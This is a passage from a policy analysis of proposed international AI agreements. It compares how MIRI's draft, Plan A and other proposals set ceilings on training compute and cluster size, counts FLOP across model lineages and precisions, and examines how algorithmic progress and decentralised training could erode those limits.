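MIRI's limits are much tighter. Its unmonitored cluster is 16 H100s, while the unlicensed clusters in the other two proposals correspond to about 1,000 and 100 chips. But MIRI's thresholds for training runs are so low that 16 H100s would still pass the post-training limit in about 73 days. A prohibited run from scratch would take the same cluster two years. Illegal post-training is therefore a much more practical violation, and it would start from a model that is already capable.

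Unlike a ceiling on training FLOP, a ceiling on FLOP/s can also apply to running a finished model (inference). Koopmanschap and Barten list processing speed without separating training from inference, so a treaty text would have to specify whether a speed ceiling covers both. If a treaty limited only training clusters, a party could use any number of chips to run a model once it was trained.

### MIRI's 16 H100s are not a maximum

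Scher and colleagues set no maximum cluster size. A party must house any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility and accept monitoring, but a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would be lawful.

At 10^20 FLOP/s, that data centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP in about 17 minutes. Inspectors who noticed a violation only after it began would have almost no time to stop it. *A Narrow Path* limits cluster size, which would slow a prohibited run, while MIRI's draft relies entirely on controlling what the chips do.

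The draft lets its technical body keep inspectors at declared sites continuously and restrict the speed of the chips or of the connections between them. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference, so slowing the connections could leave chips useful for serving customers but poor at training. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the party has to switch them off.

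Scher and colleagues chose H100-equivalents because they consider operations per second the most important property of a chip, and the H100 a familiar yardstick. They set the threshold at 16 so that almost all individuals would fall below it. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory might have. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Home internet connections provide less bandwidth than that.

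A later text of the agreement also covers any cluster whose accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s. The original commentary acknowledged that memory mattered but gave it less weight than speed. The added test covers chips that a speed test could miss because they have modest speed but a lot of memory, which makes them suitable for inference.

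### Registries without totals

Koopmanschap and Barten list no ceiling on the number of chips a country may hold for any of the four proposals from 2025, and their threshold table has no row for one. They do record ways of tracking chips. *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre and MIRI all include a registry of chip locations, and all but *A Narrow Path* track production.

MIRI's version is the most detailed. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must consolidate its larger clusters in declared facilities and submit a register of the type, number and location of its chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. START's parties also exchanged data on their forces, but they used it to check totals against the treaty's limits. MIRI's draft doesn't cap a party's total chips, so a party could report a million H100-equivalents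 one year and two million the next and still comply.

MIRI's draft comes closest to a quantity limit in its article on production. The article allows the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft gives no number, but the limit should leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". It is meant to keep parties from accumulating capacity that would shorten their breakout time. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block any limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also record a production cap in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who included Koopmanschap, but list no figure for it.

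A production cap would eventually limit the world's stock of chips, because the number of working chips settles at yearly production multiplied by a chip's lifespan. If factories make two million chips a year and each lasts five years, the stock levels off at ten million. The cap would not determine which countries hold the chips unless the parties also divided the output.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by destroying existing chips or stopping production. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this was not clearly worth losing useful AI services, because they think monitoring can work. Lawful access to chips is also one of the few rewards the agreement can offer countries that join.

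This reasoning depends on inference being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if stronger models were developed before an agreement was in place, the agreement would also have to control inference, with more invasive inspections. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the case for leaving the stock uncapped, because a large stock matters far more if the models running on it can do AI research.

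### Plan A's cap on growth

Plan A is the only one of these proposals with a published national chip figure. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which the participating countries cap growth in their production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold a year. The United States' cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. It is unclear from the passage whether the chip figure counts all chips in existence or only those made that year. Either way, it is around 300 times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

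Plan A's cap therefore slows an expansion, whereas START reduced existing forces. One reason for slowing it is the balance between countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have increased ninefold.

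Plan A limits the models themselves with a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems to study how to make more powerful ones safe. To make this enforceable, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, an estimate not examined here. Kokotajlo has also proposed dividing compute between customers and research.

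A capability ceiling addresses the concern more directly than a FLOP ceiling does, and better algorithms do not erode it. But someone must measure capability and decide when to raise the limit. According to the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A explains at length how governments would see all use of compute, but has no procedure for reaching decisions about it. That is a serious omission for a treaty. START's negotiators spent years agreeing on how many warheads to attribute to a missile, even though a missile's load is far easier to define than a model's abilities.

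Plan A also lets hardware grow while it holds back software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the plan's estimates, in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. The stock would therefore grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI software, about five times as fast. At that rate, the explosion would run about 25 times as fast as it would have without the extra compute if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

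The plan relies on a threat to destroy chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within American reach. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would rather freeze hardware and let software advance slowly, because a country can add chips later more easily than it can persuade itself to destroy them. Forethought grants that large models whose written reasoning people can read may be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning is opaque, but it still leans towards freezing hardware first. Its argument about reversibility is strong, and it also applies, in a milder form, to proposals that cap training runs but not chip stocks, since every chip added under them shortens the time a violator would need for a banned run.

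A national cap would also require the parties to agree on shares. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate, because China has more robots and the United States would object to quotas based on existing numbers. With chips, the positions would be reversed. Forethought puts the shares of compute before the deal at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else, changing to 35, 20 and 45 percent in 2040. A freeze at existing levels would preserve a tenfold American advantage over China, while Plan A's later division would reduce it to less than twofold. This may be partly why the other proposals prefer ceilings on training runs, which can be the same for everyone without anyone giving up chips.

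Plan A does not restrict consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The exemption looks safe for now, but it will become less so if training methods keep improving.

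### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have not agreed to any of these limits. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in November. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In an interview presented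 by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo advises the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules.

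## The ceiling on a single training run

A ceiling on training runs needs rules on which operations belong to a run, how to count operations of different precision, and where one run ends and the next begins. If the rules are loose, a developer can split one large training effort into several smaller runs that each stay under the ceiling. Even with tight rules, each year better training methods yield more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling gradually stops limiting capability.

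### Which operations belong to a run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Their definition includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many trial versions with different settings and keeps the best. For the largest models, the European Commission (2025) instead says developers should add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities at any stage, with some listed exceptions.

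| Computation | European Commission's cumulative count | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | A run, up to 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Adds to the same total | A separate run, up to 10^23 FLOP |
| Earlier training of parameters that the developer reuses or merges | Adds to the same total | Does not add to the new run |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | A separate run if it changes parameters |
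| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | A separate run |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | Does not count | A separate run |
| Tests of the finished model | Does not count | Does not count |

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. If a developer distils a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into a smaller one using a run of 10^25 FLOP, the Commission does not count the 10^26 FLOP towards the smaller model's total, though it may count the compute used to generate the training data. Under a prohibition, the larger model's training run would also have had to stay within the ceiling, so this exception would matter mostly for large models trained before the agreement.

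The Commission does not count experiments whose benefits reach the model only "through lessons learnt by humans". That wording fits a laboratory where people read the results and choose the next method. It is less clear how the exclusion should apply when an AI system runs the experiments and draws the lessons itself.

### Estimating the number of operations

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from the two halves of a training step. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four. A developer can also use the rule in reverse to plan a run. Under the standard case's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a model with 400 billion parameters can train on at most about 42 trillion tokens:

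10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens

The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. If a model has 3.2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion for each token, an inspector who put the larger number into the formula would get a result eight times too high.

The other method multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation, and an inspector who has both estimates can check one against the other. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for 116 days. At peak speed, the chips would perform 2 × 10^26 operations, so a declared run of 10^26 operations implies 50% utilisation. If the developer declares only 5 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 25%, and the inspector should ask what else the chips were doing.

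The two methods can give different totals even when a developer reports honestly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The European Commission excludes this recomputation, while the MIRI draft's "total operations" seems to include it, so the draft's count could be up to a third higher for the same run. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That is reasonable for deciding who must file a report, but a prohibition would need a rule for runs whose estimates fall within that margin of the limit.

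### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips work faster at lower precision, so a ceiling on operations needs a rule for whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit (FP16) equivalent. A run of 10^24 operations therefore counts as 10^24 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is exactly their ceiling, and as 2 × 10^24 in 32-bit arithmetic, which is over it.

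The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Its rule therefore differs from MIRI's only for formats above 16 bits, which are slower, so a developer trying to reach a ceiling quickly has little reason to use them. If the MIRI rule had counted only in FP16 equivalents, a developer under a ceiling of 10^24 could have performed 2 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10^24 in 4-bit. Low-precision operations may contribute somewhat less to training than precise ones, in which case the MIRI rule overcounts them, but overcounting is safer than undercounting for a prohibition.

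Numerical precision also complicates estimates of compute from chip time. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's forum post, says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while older chips are usually twice as fast. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 16-bit arithmetic could underestimate the compute used in an 8-bit run on Rubin chips more than fourfold.

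### Splitting one effort into several runs

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. A developer who reaches the ceiling can stop, save a checkpoint and start a nominally new run from it, losing almost no progress. Companies may already do something similar for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. Nesov infers from the training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published that both probably continue pretraining from earlier models instead of always starting from scratch.

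Branching takes less time. The developer copies a checkpoint to several clusters, trains each copy on different data, and merges the copies, for example by averaging their parameters. Each branch is a lawful run, and merging takes very little compute. It is uncertain how closely the result matches one continuous run of the same total size, and this probably depends on how far the branches have diverged.

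A party can also start from a model made before the agreement. The MIRI draft classes further training of such a model as post-training. Otherwise, a developer could add a full 10^24 FLOP to it.

Suppose a developer subject to the MIRI thresholds wants to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. The developer trains a base model using 10^24 FLOP, with the inspectors' approval, and needs another 2 × 10^24.

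| Counting rule | How the developer could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Most compute the model can accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 for every run | Two more runs of 10^24 | No limit |
| 10^23 for each post-training run (MIRI draft) | 20 runs of 10^23 | No limit |
| 10^23 for all post-training of one model | Impossible | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 for the model and everything it builds on | Impossible | 10^24 |

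The lower post-training limit means the developer needs ten times as many runs, but it does not cap their total compute. The approval process for runs above 10^22 FLOP would stop the developer, since the inspectors would presumably notice that twenty applications concerned the same model. The strength of this safeguard varies between versions of the draft. In *Article IV*, the version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an application counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline, but a developer could still put pressure on it by filing many applications at once.

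Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval in either version. The developer could divide the missing 2 × 10^24 FLOP into 200 such runs, which would take about four years on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. One maximum cluster from the standard case could finish them in 56 hours, but inspectors would be monitoring a cluster of that size under the MIRI draft. An inspector could argue that 200 planned stages form a single "computational process", or that they violate the general ban on activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Both arguments are reasonable, but a party could dispute them because the articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding successive runs together.

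### Counting by lineage

The alternative is to give each model a running total that it inherits from its ancestors:

lineage FLOP = this run + every earlier run whose parameters the model builds on, counting each run once

The European Commission already asks for something close to this in its guidelines. If a developer merges several sets of parameters, or starts from existing ones, the compute that produced them counts toward the new model's total. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator has therefore found lineage counting workable enough to adopt, although the Commission uses it to decide which models carry extra duties, not which ones a developer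 may train.

Counting each run once matters when branches are merged. If a base model takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP and two branches each add 3 × 10^25, each branch has a lineage total of 7 × 10^25. Adding these totals gives 1.4 × 10^26, which is over the standard ceiling but includes the base model twice. Counting the base model once gives the correct total of exactly 10^26.

A strict lineage ceiling would prevent any further training of existing models that already exceed it. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could never train it again, even to repair a security flaw. A compromise would reset the counters of existing models to zero when the agreement takes effect and give each model a single allowance of 10^23 FLOP for all later training. This allowance would be 2% of the original compute for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 0.1% for one trained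 with 10^26 FLOP.

Even such a small allowance could matter, because post-training can improve a model without matching the scale of pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures from Kaplan for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, was nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic index of capability tests. The report does not give the compute behind those gains, so the figures don't show whether 10^23 is too much.

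Lineage counting also has a gap. A party could train a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then use another 5 × 10^25 to train each of ten specialised versions, for programming, chemistry and so on. Each version would be exactly at the ceiling of 10^26, but the party would have used 5.5 × 10^26 in total. It could use the versions together by sending each question to the right specialist. Because the party never merges their parameters, no lineage would exceed the ceiling. Closing this gap would require a ceiling on a party's total training compute as well as on each model.

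Inspectors would also need to know where a run starts. This is easy if they are present, because a new model begins with random numbers, unlike one that has already been trained. It is harder if they receive only a finished model and an account of its origins.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling erodes

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth C × r^t operations at the starting date. For years the usual estimate of r was three, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that MIRI cites. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts it at about six. The table applies both rates to the standard ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. The last two columns show how low the ceiling would have to go to keep the permitted capability constant.

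| Years | Worth of a 10^26 run, threefold rate | Worth of a 10^26 run, sixfold rate | Constant-capability ceiling, threefold rate | Constant-capability ceiling, sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

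A fixed ceiling becomes ten times looser in 25 months at the threefold rate and in about 15 months at the sixfold rate. The party in the standard case can perform 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year with its whole chip stock. At the sixfold rate, a single lawful run would be equivalent to that much compute after a little over three years. Measurement errors are minor by comparison, since a 30% error equals less than two months of progress at that rate.

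Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that this erosion is already well advanced. Kaplan adds that many took considerably less, and he credits algorithmic progress. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than 10^26. Without restrictions on research, a run at that ceiling would match a 10^26 run of 2026 after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. For a 2026 frontier model that took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the times would be 3.1 and 1.9 years.

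The disclosure covers only one company, and "most" allows exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. As an outsider, he guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and that the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, so making an equally good model with those methods would still take about 10^26. He also notes that the number format behind Anthropic's figure is unknown, which alone could change how the figure compares with a ceiling.

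Algorithmic progress may also be slower under a low ceiling than at the frontier. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and are useful only in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer confined to 10^24 FLOP would not get the full benefit of methods that suit 10^26, so rates of progress measured on frontier models probably overstate how fast a strict ceiling loses its effect.

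But the rate may rise. IT之家 reports that McCandlish, Kaplan's colleague at Anthropic, expects capabilities to improve faster as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. In that case, a schedule based on past rates could lower the ceiling too slowly.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker argued against such limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). MIRI defends thresholds but accepts several objections, citing Hooker. Compute tracks risk only roughly, since good data and algorithms can make a model trained with less compute more capable than one trained with more. Researchers know much less about the effects of compute used after pretraining, or for longer thinking when a model is in use, than about the effects of pretraining compute. The methods of counting compute also remain ambiguous.

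These objections are weaker when thresholds are used only to identify models that deserve scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler intended. A rough measure is adequate for that, because if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the only consequence for its developer is an examination. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works this way.

A badly placed threshold still causes problems. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. He supports 10^25 even though he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objections that 10^25 would burden smaller developers and is about a hundredth of the training compute of leading models, which he puts at roughly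 10^27. Kaplan's figures weaken his second point, since the training compute of at least some frontier models is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

A badly set threshold does more harm when it is a prohibition. Setting it too low deprives the world of useful models, while setting it too high may let someone lawfully build the superintelligence the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a capability limit can be applied only after the model exists. Forecasting does not solve this, because scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict a model's loss from its compute, and someone still has to translate loss into abilities such as doing AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI calls its own ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with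 the methods available before the agreement.

This defence of a low ceiling is sound, since ignorance about the dangerous level is a reason for caution and Hooker's objections do not supply a better quantity to measure in advance. But it assumes that training methods do not improve, which is why MIRI pairs the ceiling with restrictions on research. Its list of approved techniques would keep new algorithms out of lawful runs above 10^22 FLOP. If such restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the ceiling would take nearly six years to become ten times looser, instead of 15 months.

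Plan A instead requires developers to publish their algorithmic advances and relies on governments to monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this approach, because small unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed. Publication does at least let inspectors see how far methods have improved, whereas under a research ban they would have to estimate what secret projects had found.

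A limit on pretraining loss would erode less than a limit on compute, because a more efficient pretraining method would lower the loss and bring the developer closer to the limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. But Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, and Radar Digital reports his concern that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 against 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so they would have to agree on a test before they could share a limit.

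An agreement can instead keep counting FLOP and lower the ceiling as methods improve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. Because an unchanged ceiling becomes less restrictive as methods improve, the veto favors whichever country wants weaker limits. If the ceiling instead fell every year unless both countries agreed to stop, the country that wanted weaker limits would need the other's agreement.

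However, no schedule can keep up the sixfold rate for long. After five years, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can complete a run of that size in about nine days.

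## The ceiling on cluster size

A ceiling on cluster size applies to visible equipment, so inspectors can check it by counting chips, without reading the owner's code. To enforce a ceiling on training runs, they must work out how many operations a set of chips has performed, usually from records.

The ceiling also limits how quickly a developer could finish a forbidden run. In the standard case, a developer who ignored the run ceiling would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP on one maximum-size cluster, and other governments could use that time to notice and respond. But a developer who could join ten clusters would need only about four months. The value of the ceiling therefore depends on how the agreement defines a cluster and how well separate sites can train a single model.

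### Three tests for a cluster

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are in the same place | Machines that stand together unconnected, which their owner could quickly cable up | Machines at separate sites |
| The links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s | A cluster split between buildings and joined by fast fibre | Sites joined by slower links |
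| The chips are networked to perform workloads together | Sites that share a job, however slow the link between them | Nothing on paper, but inspectors must know what the chips are doing |

Three servers in one building, with eight H100s each, count as a cluster of 24 under the location test, even if no cable connects them. The draft does not specify how close chips must be to count as "physically co-located", so an annex would have to specify whether two buildings on one campus count as one location.

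An inspector can apply the location and bandwidth tests by looking at equipment. The joint-work test depends on how the equipment is used, but without it the definition would not work for modern training methods. A US reporting rule proposed under a 2023 executive order had no joint-work test. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second with connections of more than 300 Gbit/s. Two large sites with a slower link between them would have counted as two clusters, even while they trained one model.

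Scher and colleagues' agreement also forbids parties to split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid the definition. Secretly training one model on many small groups of chips would therefore violate the agreement, but it would be hard to detect.

### Why 16 chips, and not 64

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise between slowing violators and keeping inspections manageable. A lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller sites, which are harder to locate. Scher and colleagues say the limit might still have to fall to 8, which would double the time a prohibited training run would take from two years to four. They also consider phasing the rule in, with ten days to declare sites of more than 100,000 chips, another thirty for those of more than 10,000, and so on. Phasing would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but it would give states more time to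 hide chips.

One published objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is much stricter than necessary. The largest training runs have taken about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computation in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. A limit of 64 H100s would be enough to keep unmonitored clusters 50 years away from a frontier run, even if algorithms were ten times as efficient.

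This objection treats today's frontier as the level to prevent, whereas the draft prohibits anything above 10^24 FLOP. 64 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach that in about six months. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small, because progress at the sixfold yearly rate would use it up in about 15 months. But the right size for an unmonitored cluster depends on the run ceiling, and the objection has force against a looser agreement. Under the standard case's run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a single cluster of 64 H100s would need about 50 years for a maximum run, so lowering the cluster limit to 16 would add many inspections but little safety.

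### How separate sites train one model

Developers commonly divide training by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. In ordinary training, each group calculates a gradient, a list of how the parameters should change to fit its own data better. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same average, so all copies stay identical. They repeat this at every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

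The exchange is fast inside a data centre but far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model with 671 billion parameters over home connections that upload at 60 Mbit/s. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

In 2023 researchers published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which makes the exchanges rare:

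1. All sites start from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these movements and use the average to update the shared starting point.
5. Every site takes the updated parameters and begins again.

With M sites, the averaged movement is:

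average movement = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

This cuts the total traffic by a factor of H. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and their average can be worse than a model trained in one piece. According to Epoch AI, the inventors could raise H to 500 with only a small loss of quality. Later versions send the update in fragments while training continues, and compress it by sending fewer bits for each parameter or only the largest changes.

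Two formulas show when a slow link stops mattering:

communication time = 2 × P × b ÷ B

computing time = H × 6 × P × T ÷ S

P is the number of parameters, b the bits sent for each one, B the bandwidth in bits per second, T the tokens a site processes in one step and S the site's achieved speed in FLOP/s. The 2 stands for one upload and one download. If communication takes less time than computing, a site can exchange updates in the background without losing time. P appears in both formulas, so a larger model does not change the ratio of communication time to computing time. A faster site raises that ratio because it finishes its local steps sooner.

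Suppose ten maximum clusters from the standard case train a model with 400 billion parameters, and each processes 6.3 million tokens per step. One step takes about 1.5 seconds. Over a link of 5 Gbit/s, exchanging full 32-bit gradients takes 85 minutes. A run of 10^26 FLOP has about 660,000 steps, so exchanging gradients at every step would take more than a century. If the clusters instead take 500 local steps between exchanges and send 4 bits per parameter, each round has 12.6 minutes of computation and 10.7 minutes of communication, and the link no longer slows them down.

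### What developers have achieved

Large companies already train single models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, though the distances between the centres are not public. Companies split training this way because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to enlarge single sites to several gigawatts first.

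Google DeepMind has since shown that such runs do not need special cables. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), reports that eight separately trained copies matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so a broken site does not stop the rest.

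Other groups have trained models over the public internet. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, Rahman and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), *Covenant-72B*. The compute figure for Consilience is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
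|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, so a large decentralised run can still produce a weak model. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6% and which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. The comparison is loose, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the two models used different data and training recipes. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the Covenant run. Participants took 30 local steps between exchanges and compressed their updates 146-fold, and a scoring system filtered out bad contributions.

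Covenant-72B was far below frontier scale, but training it used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Forecasts about decentralised training usually estimate when it will reach the frontier, but the important date for an agreement is when it will reach the ceiling on training runs, which may be much sooner.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because organisers would have to gather enormous numbers of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment,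 about $30 billion, could perform around 3 × 10^27. These comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large as today's.

That is somewhat reassuring about volunteers but not about governments, because the party in the standard case already owns a million chips and only needs to connect them.

Cluster limits restrict reinforcement learning even less than pretraining. Much of the work is running copies of the model on practice tasks, and those copies can use parameters a few steps out of date. More than 800 scattered machines or groups of machines produced the practice attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the parameters.

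### Ten linked clusters

Linking ten maximum clusters would cut the standard case's 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP to about 12, if linking cost nothing.

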